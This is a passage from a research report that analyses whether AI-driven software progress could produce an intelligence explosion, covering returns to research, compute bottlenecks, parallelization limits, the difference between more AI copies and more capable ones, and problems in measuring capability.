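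These cases are plausible. Tadepalli's estimate of r for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If that uncertainty is roughly lognormal, there is nearly a one in five chance that r lies between 0.8 and 1. In that range there would be no software explosion, but with chips growing 2.5× a year, effective compute would eventually grow at least 98× a year, as long as r stayed constant and nothing else limited growth.

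Sceptics about an explosion can also accept that progress will be very fast. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. The host of the blog that published the essay wrote in its introduction that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion. In a later post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the host doubted that AI safety debates should centre on whether one will happen.

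That doubt is justified if the question is only whether AI will soon become dangerous. A convincing argument that r is below 1 would rule out a software explosion, but it would provide little reassurance unless r were well below 1. Progress can be dangerously fast without being explosive, so a definition of explosive progress can't be expected to cover every dangerous case.

The growth-rate definition is still useful because it identifies what the pace depends on. Above the threshold, software progress keeps accelerating even if the supply of new chips stops, whereas below it the pace depends on the number of chips continuing to grow. This affects what governments could do, since, as Eth and Davidson note, most proposals for regulating AI focus on hardware. It also affects who can influence the pace. Greenblatt and Mallen observe that a large expansion of chip production makes an AI developer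 dependent on many other companies after the world has seen how powerful its AI is.

Even below the threshold, however, restricting chips would slow software progress only gradually. Suppose the stock of chips stops growing after software has reached its long-run pace, again with λ = 0.6 and earlier chip growth of 2.5× a year. The growth rate of software then takes about 22 months to halve. In that time, software improves about 100-fold at r = 0.8 and about 33,000-fold at r = 0.9.

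## Whether software can sustain the loop alone

Better software can let more AI researchers run on a fixed number of chips, because each one needs less compute, but it may not let them do more experiments. Machine learning is largely experimental, and researchers often can't tell whether a change to a training method will help until they have trained a model with it. If there are already too few chips to test every promising idea, a million more researchers might mostly add to the untested ideas.

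Better planning would relieve the shortage for a while. But once experiments were as well designed as possible, each further gain in software would require more experiments, and progress would slow. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he thinks one is plausible.

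### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other. They are complements if a shortage of one limits the usefulness of the other. For example, a bus company with ten buses gains little from its hundredth driver.

Economists often describe both cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

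In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The weight α is how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ (rho) is how easily one can replace the other. When ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Some papers use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if σ is below 1.

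If ρ is negative, extra labour can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. For example, with ρ = −0.2, equal weights and compute fixed at 1, the first term in the brackets stays at 0.5. The second term is 0.5 × L^(−0.2), which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The sum in the brackets therefore falls from 1 towards 0.5, and the pace rises from 1 towards 0.5^(−5) = 32, so even unlimited AI researchers would make progress only about 32 times as fast.

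The table gives the pace for other values of ρ, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Progress 32 times as fast could not last on fixed chips, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. With a β of 0.5, even unlimited researchers would produce only today's growth rate once software was 1,024 times as good.

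Acceleration ends long before the pace reaches its ceiling. Suppose ρ = −0.2, β has a more favourable value of 0.3, and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. At first, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.5%, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by 0.3%, so growth speeds up. But each extra researcher helps less as labour becomes plentiful. The two effects are equal when software is about 70 times as good, and the growth rate peaks there at only 1.5 times its starting value. It falls back to that starting value when software is about 8,000 times as good. At ρ = 0, the gain from 1% more labour would stay at 0.5%, and growth would keep accelerating.

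### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Researchers at Epoch AI had raised the objection using an estimate from American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7 and ρ about −0.4. That gives a ceiling of about 6, and they argued that a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, giving ceilings from about 2 to 100. He gives several reasons to doubt that these figures apply to AI research.

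The estimates come from workplaces where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply AI labour by many orders of magnitude. It is hard to tell from such a narrow range whether there is a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. Under the formula, doubling labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ = 0 and 1.40 times as fast if ρ = −0.2. But adding more labour can speed up progress without limit if ρ = 0, and by a factor of at most 32 if ρ = −0.2.

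Estimates over longer periods also tend to find a higher ρ. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers until they invent methods that suit it. Davidson thinks AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. He also notes that, in the extreme, unlimited AI researchers could do an experiment's calculations in their heads. This wouldn't help with a fixed supply of chips, because the AI researchers would run on the same chips and need far more compute than the experiment itself.

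A better argument is that studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better researchers choose better experiments, so they get more out of the same chips. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgment of AI systems with that of human experts, expresses this advantage as a multiplier on experimental compute. It uses a multiplier that doubles every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or grows about 16% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated 9% per point, compared with the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but they left out this effect. If AI directed all experiments and these took up two thirds of research spending, better judgment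 would add roughly another 10% per point, enough to pass the threshold.

AI is not yet in that position. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Better judgment can also only help so much, because even a researcher who always picked the best experiment would still have to run it.

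Davidson's estimate of ρ rests mostly on intuition about the ceiling. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant labour could optimise every piece of code, run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early. A thought experiment also supports a high ceiling. If a company's researchers all thought ten times more slowly than today's, it would presumably make much slower progress, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster thinking ran out at exactly the human level. Sceptics can reply that researchers at AI companies already ask for more compute, which suggests that experiments are holding them back.

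Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He thinks compute bottlenecks would then have little effect until AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. That view is somewhat optimistic, because with a thousand times as much labour, progress at ρ = −0.2 is already only a third as fast as at ρ = 0.

He gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. If software contributed about 3.2× a year in 2025, software progress would have to be ten times as fast on average. The ceiling of 6 from manufacturing would rule out that pace even if ideas never got harder to find.

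### Compute or near-frontier experiments

Davidson also argues that compute matters to researchers only as a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs grow together. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace for any value of ρ. The ceiling therefore disappears, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1, as in the simpler model.

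This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. Researchers may instead need near-frontier experiments, each using a constant fraction, perhaps 1%, of the compute in the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments researchers can run, because they improve the experimental models and the frontier model equally.

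The distinction is central to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first work out what an explosion would require after AI can replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, the usual condition.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × λ must be larger than β, where γ is the weight of compute.
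- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion too, which they consider fairly implausible.

Their method relies on prices. If labour becomes more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds. They collected headcounts, wages and chip rental prices, which gave them 27 observations, one per company per year.

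Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. In the first specification, this gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so compute and labour are strong substitutes. The second specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. Training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. This gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

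The contrast largely holds when Whitfill and Wu use only data from DeepMind, for which they have the best wage data, or leave out 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research. Their check using a different calculation of the price of compute is less reassuring than they suggest, because it lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1, though within about one standard error of it.

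The data on research compute are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for it, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and the second specification can pick up only changes in headcount. They warn that the estimate from this specification "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed. Even the 2024 ratio is doubtful, since by another estimate OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently.

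Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both results, and Cunningham and colleagues call them inconclusive. The first specification has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the answer as drastically as it does. Whitfill and Wu's paper does show that the answer depends heavily on what experiments researchers need. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, and they also think the issue depends on whether experiments must grow along with frontier training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but small experiments may become less informative as frontier models get larger.

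A developer could also try to avoid the problem by keeping its best model at the same level of ability for a while and reducing the compute needed to train and run it. Experiments would also need less compute, and the growing AI workforce could later apply its discoveries to one large training run. The number of AI researchers would explode first, and their ability would increase afterwards.

### What fixed compute does to r

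The Cobb–Douglas case, where σ equals 1, lies between a hard ceiling and no bottleneck. Extra labour always helps, but less than extra labour and compute together. Ho and Whitfill use this case to adjust estimates of r.

Ho and Whitfill need the elasticity of research effort to compute, which is the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more compute. In a competitive market, a company that spends its money well has an elasticity equal to compute's share of its research budget. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader range of research spending, Ho and Whitfill get about 75%. They settle on an elasticity of two thirds.

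With chips fixed, this divides r by three, which is how their OpenAI estimate fell to 0.32. Their estimates based on published papers, which had central values of 1.2 to 1.9 according to Chan and colleagues, fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, also below the threshold of 1. For the loop to accelerate, r would have to be above 3 before the adjustment.

Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller adjustment for fixed experimental compute, from about 4 to 3. If they had made a threefold cut and kept their later steps the same, their final estimate would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. This adjustment therefore matters more than most of the disagreements about historical data. The threefold cut is too large if experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, and too small if σ is below 1. It also assumes that companies divide their budgets well, which is hard to check in such a fast-growing industry.

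Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. AI companies could randomly assign different compute budgets to researchers and measure how much each group discovers. Other studies could test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or separate the contributions of better data and better algorithms. But few organisations have enough compute to test algorithms at frontier scale.

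Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as compute, and using AI labour in place of people to keep the cost down. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help show which input is scarcer now. They would provide little evidence about a ceiling, for the same reason that studies of factories provide little.

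### Software gains that depended on scale

Davidson argues from the historical record that near-frontier experiments are not the bottleneck. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

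That reply depends on how researchers measure algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with 21.7 times if their separate gains had multiplied. Even after including published estimates for changes they did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times.

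The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grows with compute. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, the early Transformer is estimated to have been 352 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2023. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. Smaller improvements bring the total efficiency gain to a factor of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

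The result means that measured software efficiency can grow without any new discoveries. Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, because larger training runs increase the Transformer's advantage. But its efficiency relative to a standard Transformer of the same size doesn't rise. If compute stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop too.

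Estimates of r that use these measurements may therefore be too high for a loop on fixed chips. A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5× a year, while a 100-fold gain is about 1.5×. For the same research effort, using the lower figure would cut the estimate of r by more than half.

A cut that large is probably too severe, because a developer in a software explosion would have a fixed but huge stock of chips. If the developer discovered an architecture as far ahead of the Transformer as the Transformer was of the LSTM, it could use the whole advantage immediately. Discovering one would be harder, because a change that helps at large scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment.

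Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and the exact multipliers depend on how well the LSTM would have scaled. Their analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gains even when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% either way. This weakens Davidson's historical reply, because some of the progress that seemed not to slow came from larger training runs.

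They also did no experiments on training data, which could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to be too small to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can produce their own data by attempting problems and learning from automatic checks. AI research partly allows this too, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. In biology, models may need data from slow laboratory work, so even if the loop sustained itself in AI research, other abilities might improve more slowly.

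### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plentiful experiments, research could not be divided among an unlimited number of researchers working at the same time. In the Jones equation, each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same factor, however many researchers there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

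Trammell identifies two obstacles in AI research. The first is that experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. The second is that a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and can combine their results. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. This might allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but the number would still be finite.

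He calls whatever raises this limit "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project. The limit turns into a ceiling on how fast software can improve, and the outcome depends on how the ceiling moves:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling doesn't hold back progress, and the usual condition on r decides whether there is an explosion.
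- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology being developed, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it rise indefinitely.

Suppose software doubles twice a year before automation, r is well above 1, and coordination limits progress to ten doublings a year. If that limit never changes, progress accelerates to ten doublings a year, or about 1,000×, and then continues at that constant exponential rate. This is the third case, which is not an explosion by the growth-rate definition. If the limit instead rises by 5% with each doubling of software, as in the second case, growth keeps accelerating and reaches a singularity about 25 months after progress first hits the limit.

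Past data can therefore rule out an explosion more easily than they can establish one. If software has grown more slowly than research inputs, so that r is below 1, there is no explosion in Trammell's model either. If it has grown faster, whether an explosion occurs also depends on parallelization technology, which hardly anyone has measured. A shortage of researchers was probably the tighter limit in the past, so the data contain little information about what happens when researchers are abundant.

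The limit applies mainly to adding more researchers. Trammell notes that automation could also speed up research by making each AI system more intelligent, or by giving a team of AIs a wider range of approaches than a human team has. Currently, copies of the same model tend to share biases, which makes large teams less useful.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and the same deadline. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. At some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or interfere with one another. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves, and therefore whether the ceiling is likely to keep rising or to settle at a fixed rate of growth.

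## Effective compute is not the same as intelligence

Suppose none of these bottlenecks holds, and software efficiency grows faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Effective compute would then do the same, but intelligence might not, because a developer can use the gain to run more AI systems without making any of them more intelligent.

### More copies or better ones

In the standard model of a software explosion, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and leaves their ability unchanged. Ord argues that this describes an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion.

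Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day. If expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A tenfold gain in efficiency would raise that to 200 million without making any of them more capable.

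Tadepalli doubts that having more researchers can make up for lower ability in this way. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues also suspect that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If they are right, extra copies add less to research than the standard model implies, and gains in ability add more.

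Ord nonetheless regards the labour explosion as "something of a lower bound". The AI workforce can work on intelligence as well as efficiency, and the best plan presumably includes both, so progress should be at least as fast as in a model that allows only efficiency gains. This argument works if AI can already do all of the research. If some tasks still need people, or more ability than the copies have, a labour explosion can stall, in which case the model overstates progress.

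The distinction also affects what r measures. Chan and colleagues consider two kinds of software gain. Better inference efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Better training efficiency lets the same chips train a more capable system. This second gain fits the same equation only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, although the size of the workforce depends on inference efficiency, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns.

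Cunningham and colleagues model training efficiency and inference efficiency as separate stocks, each of which can speed up research on the other. If the training loop has a strength of 0.8 and the route through inference adds 0.3, for example, the total is 1.1 and capabilities accelerate. But if cheaper AI labour stops helping with research on training, growth in the number of copies can accelerate while growth in their ability does not.

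Some evidence suggests that extra AI labour soon stops helping. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run. Better agents might level off later, but that gain would come from greater ability rather than more AI labour.

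### Why an explosion needs both

Tadepalli distinguishes copies from ability in a model of AI research. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency, ν, is AI's output per unit of compute on those tasks. The number of human researchers, L, and the amount of inference compute, Z, are fixed. The AI workforce, measured in human-researcher equivalents, is X = ν × Z.

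As the level of technology A rises, both margins improve:

share of tasks that only humans can do: 1 − α = A^(−μ)

efficiency: ν = c × A^η.

If technology improves by 1%, the human-only share shrinks by μ% and the AI workforce grows by η%. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. The Jones equation then gives the rate of progress that research produces, with λ and β as before.

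The table applies the model to a company with 100 human researchers, using Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ. Each entry is the total research capacity in researcher equivalents.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce of 1,000 | AI workforce of 100,000 | Unlimited AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 430 | 580 | 590 |
| 80% | 990 | 5,200 | 6,200 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 96,000 | 13 million |

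Efficiency alone fails because of the tasks that only people can do. When AI can do half of the tasks, expanding its workforce from 1,000 to infinity raises research capacity only from 430 to 590. Economists call this a Baumol effect: the activities that do not become more productive end up limiting the whole. The ceiling is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

With σ at 0.61, halving the human-only share raises this ceiling about 5.9-fold. The gain is more than twofold because people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and those tasks also limit overall output less.

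Greater capability alone is not enough, because it spreads the same compute over more tasks. With an AI workforce of 1,000, research capacity cannot exceed the combined human and AI workforce, L + X, or 1,100, however many tasks AI learns to do. The company reaches that limit when AI can do about 91% of the tasks. Beyond that point, the AI workforce is spread so thinly that people are more productive if they return to some of the tasks AI can already do. Research capacity stops growing, while ideas continue to get harder to find.

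In the long run, research capacity grows with technology at the slower of two rates, η for the AI workforce and μ/(1−σ) for the human ceiling. An explosion therefore requires both of these conditions:

efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β.

Dividing by the right-hand sides turns them into two returns, each of which must be above 1:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β).

The efficiency condition is that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the AI workforce, and the capability condition is that it more than doubles the human ceiling. The smaller of the two returns determines the outcome.

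Tadepalli uses "efficiency" in a slightly unusual sense that includes an AI model writing better code at the same cost, because one excellent performance of a task is worth several adequate ones. This still treats quality as interchangeable with quantity, which he objected to in the standard model, though he finds it more acceptable within a single task. It also prevents his model from representing an explosion driven by superhuman judgment about which research to pursue.

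In this model, AI never quite takes over every task. If it did, the human ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition (the familiar r > 1) would remain. The capability condition therefore matters most on the way to full automation.

### What the estimates show

To estimate the two returns, Tadepalli uses six inputs. The growth rates are natural logarithms of yearly factors.

| Input | Central value | Range |
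|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5× a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4× a year) | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 (6.9× a year) | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency return is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. In the simulations described below, its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

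The capability return takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, where length is how long a skilled person needs. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The tail index k describes how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He counts only horizon growth that comes from software, because a software intelligence explosion must happen on fixed hardware. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

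Tadepalli then drew random values for all six inputs 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition held in 7%, and neither held in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. The data also come from different periods, and the model leaves out experimental compute, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

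The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. This result is more robust because it does not depend on how fast research staff grew, a figure that divides both returns. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs.

The central efficiency figure is fragile, however. It is a weighted average of four estimates, and half the weight goes to an estimate that the inference compute needed for a given score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year. That estimate comes from a small set of models with downloadable weights, and using it alone would raise the efficiency return to 1.36. Another estimate counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training, and using it alone would lower the return to about 0.1.

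The capability figure has more room for error. Its estimate of k relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, but if k were at the bottom of its range, the return would still be about 1.4. If σ were zero, it would be about 1.35. Both changes together would lower it to 0.54. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. Growth that fast would raise the capability return to about 5, but it would make little difference to the overall result because the efficiency condition would be no easier to meet.

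### Narrow abilities and growth spurts

Even if both conditions held, the explosion would be in the ability to do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the condition for software progress to accelerate doesn't include broad capabilities.

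Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if software gains continue to improve them. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 1.2, but each 1% rise in efficiency reduces the payoff to broad capabilities from further efficiency gains by 0.3%. Cunningham and colleagues call this change in the payoff a superelasticity. The total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, below the 1 needed for them to accelerate. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate of efficiency by 15% but lowers the growth rate of broad capabilities by about 7%.

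Effective compute may grow without a matching gain in intelligence, partly because AI learns most easily from tasks that can be checked automatically, as much of the work of optimising algorithms can. Ord points out that even with unlimited effective compute, performance may level off in fields without a clear way to grade results. The resulting system might then still not be better than people at everything. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence.

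The separation between narrow and broad progress may not last. A system that is good only at optimising benchmarks might still discover how to make AI learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues note that such discoveries could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. A narrow explosion therefore makes a broad one more likely, but does not guarantee it.

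Uneven abilities can also interrupt acceleration within AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Because the costs add, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two processes in this way:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total resources needed fall from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement brings the total to 50.5. However much the second process improves, overall efficiency can't more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while the easy process improves, then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other one too.

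A low ceiling on improvement has a similar effect. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, improvements can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and to help less with designing new architectures, where testing takes more resources. Early acceleration in easily checked work would therefore be weak evidence of how far the whole loop could go.

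### Abilities have no natural unit

This report has so far treated capability as a number that can grow faster or slower. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is no good vertical axis for a graph of it. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no existing measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same difference in ability. Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or that a new model is "a big leap" depend on having such a unit.

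Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising tenfold every four years. Ord thinks neither description is clearly better. In one of his arguments, Thorstad counted chess among the fields in which exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains. That argument is weaker because gains that are linear in Elo are exponential in odds.

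The same ambiguity affects general measures of AI. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. If software gains count in the same way, effective compute that grew 10× a year would raise the index by a steady 15 points or so a year. Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as e raised to the index, and by that measure the same models would improve about three-million-fold a year.

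The test for acceleration avoids this problem. It multiplies the effect of efficiency on capability by the effect of capability on research, and a change of scale that increases one decreases the other by the same factor. The threshold of 15% more research productivity per index point is therefore the same for either definition of capability. Researchers can use the test to determine whether software efficiency will accelerate, but it does not provide a unit of intelligence.

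Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On that view, intelligence is capability per unit of input, such as data or compute. An efficiency explosion could then count partly as an intelligence explosion, even if older systems could do everything the new ones can, given more resources.

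Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a system makes a mistake on 10% of its tasks, and the error rate falls by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per mistake rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 over four years, and becomes infinite in the fifth. This looks like a singularity on a graph, but the system has only reached 100% accuracy on one kind of task. Ord compares it to a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the way physicists describe an object and disappears when they describe it differently.

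METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A model with an infinite horizon could complete tasks like those in the test, however long, without failing. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another model might solve much harder problems with less compute. The longest tasks in the test take people about 16 hours, so METR cannot estimate horizons far beyond that.

The tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much real research lacks. Tadepalli's capability return assumes that a longer horizon on these tasks means AI can do a larger share of research. If AI progress on messier tasks lags behind, the capability condition could be much closer to failing than a return of 3.45 suggests.

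### Is exponential growth still not enough?

If growth can be exponential on one scale and linear on another, the claim that exponential growth is not enough for an explosion has no meaning until we name the quantity being measured. The claim is fairly clear for effective compute because doubling it is roughly equivalent to doubling the number of chips, although the value of software gains can vary with the scale of training. Shorter doubling times therefore reflect a real change in the world and can't result just from changing the scale.

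Steady exponential growth in effective compute appears on the Epoch index as a steady gain in points per year. If intelligence is measured on that index, the claim that exponential growth in effective compute is not enough for a software intelligence explosion becomes the claim that a steady gain in points per year is not enough. Requiring the index itself to grow faster than exponentially would be a far stricter condition.

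The next table shows the difference, assuming that the index keeps rising with the logarithm of effective compute.

| Doubling times of effective compute (months) | Effective compute | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, ... | Exponential | Linear |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5, ... | Super-exponential, but always finite | Roughly exponential |
| 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5, ... | Infinite after 36 months | Infinite after 36 months |

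Changing the scale can remove super-exponential growth, as it does in the second row, but it does not remove the singularity in the third row. Ord explains that if a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. He calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other, so switching between similar measures can neither create nor remove a singularity.

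This gives the strictest definition of an explosion, infinite capabilities in finite time, an advantage over definitions that require only a growth rate that keeps rising. Exponential growth fails the strict definition on every similar scale. Under the looser definitions, the second row of the table is an explosion when measured in effective compute but roughly exponential growth when measured on the index. Tadepalli's condition excludes that row, because growth that meets the condition always ends in a singularity, which would also appear on the index. But the advantage exists only in models, because a finite stretch of progress has no such feature that stays the same on every scale.

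Even in a model, it matters whether the measures are similar. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability depends on software efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T.

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Beyond that, better software adds nothing because the developer lacks the compute to take advantage of it. Efficiency and effective compute could grow without limit while capability stayed at 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues think developers might avoid this limit by looking for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Companies have had little reason to look for them while their supply of chips was growing.

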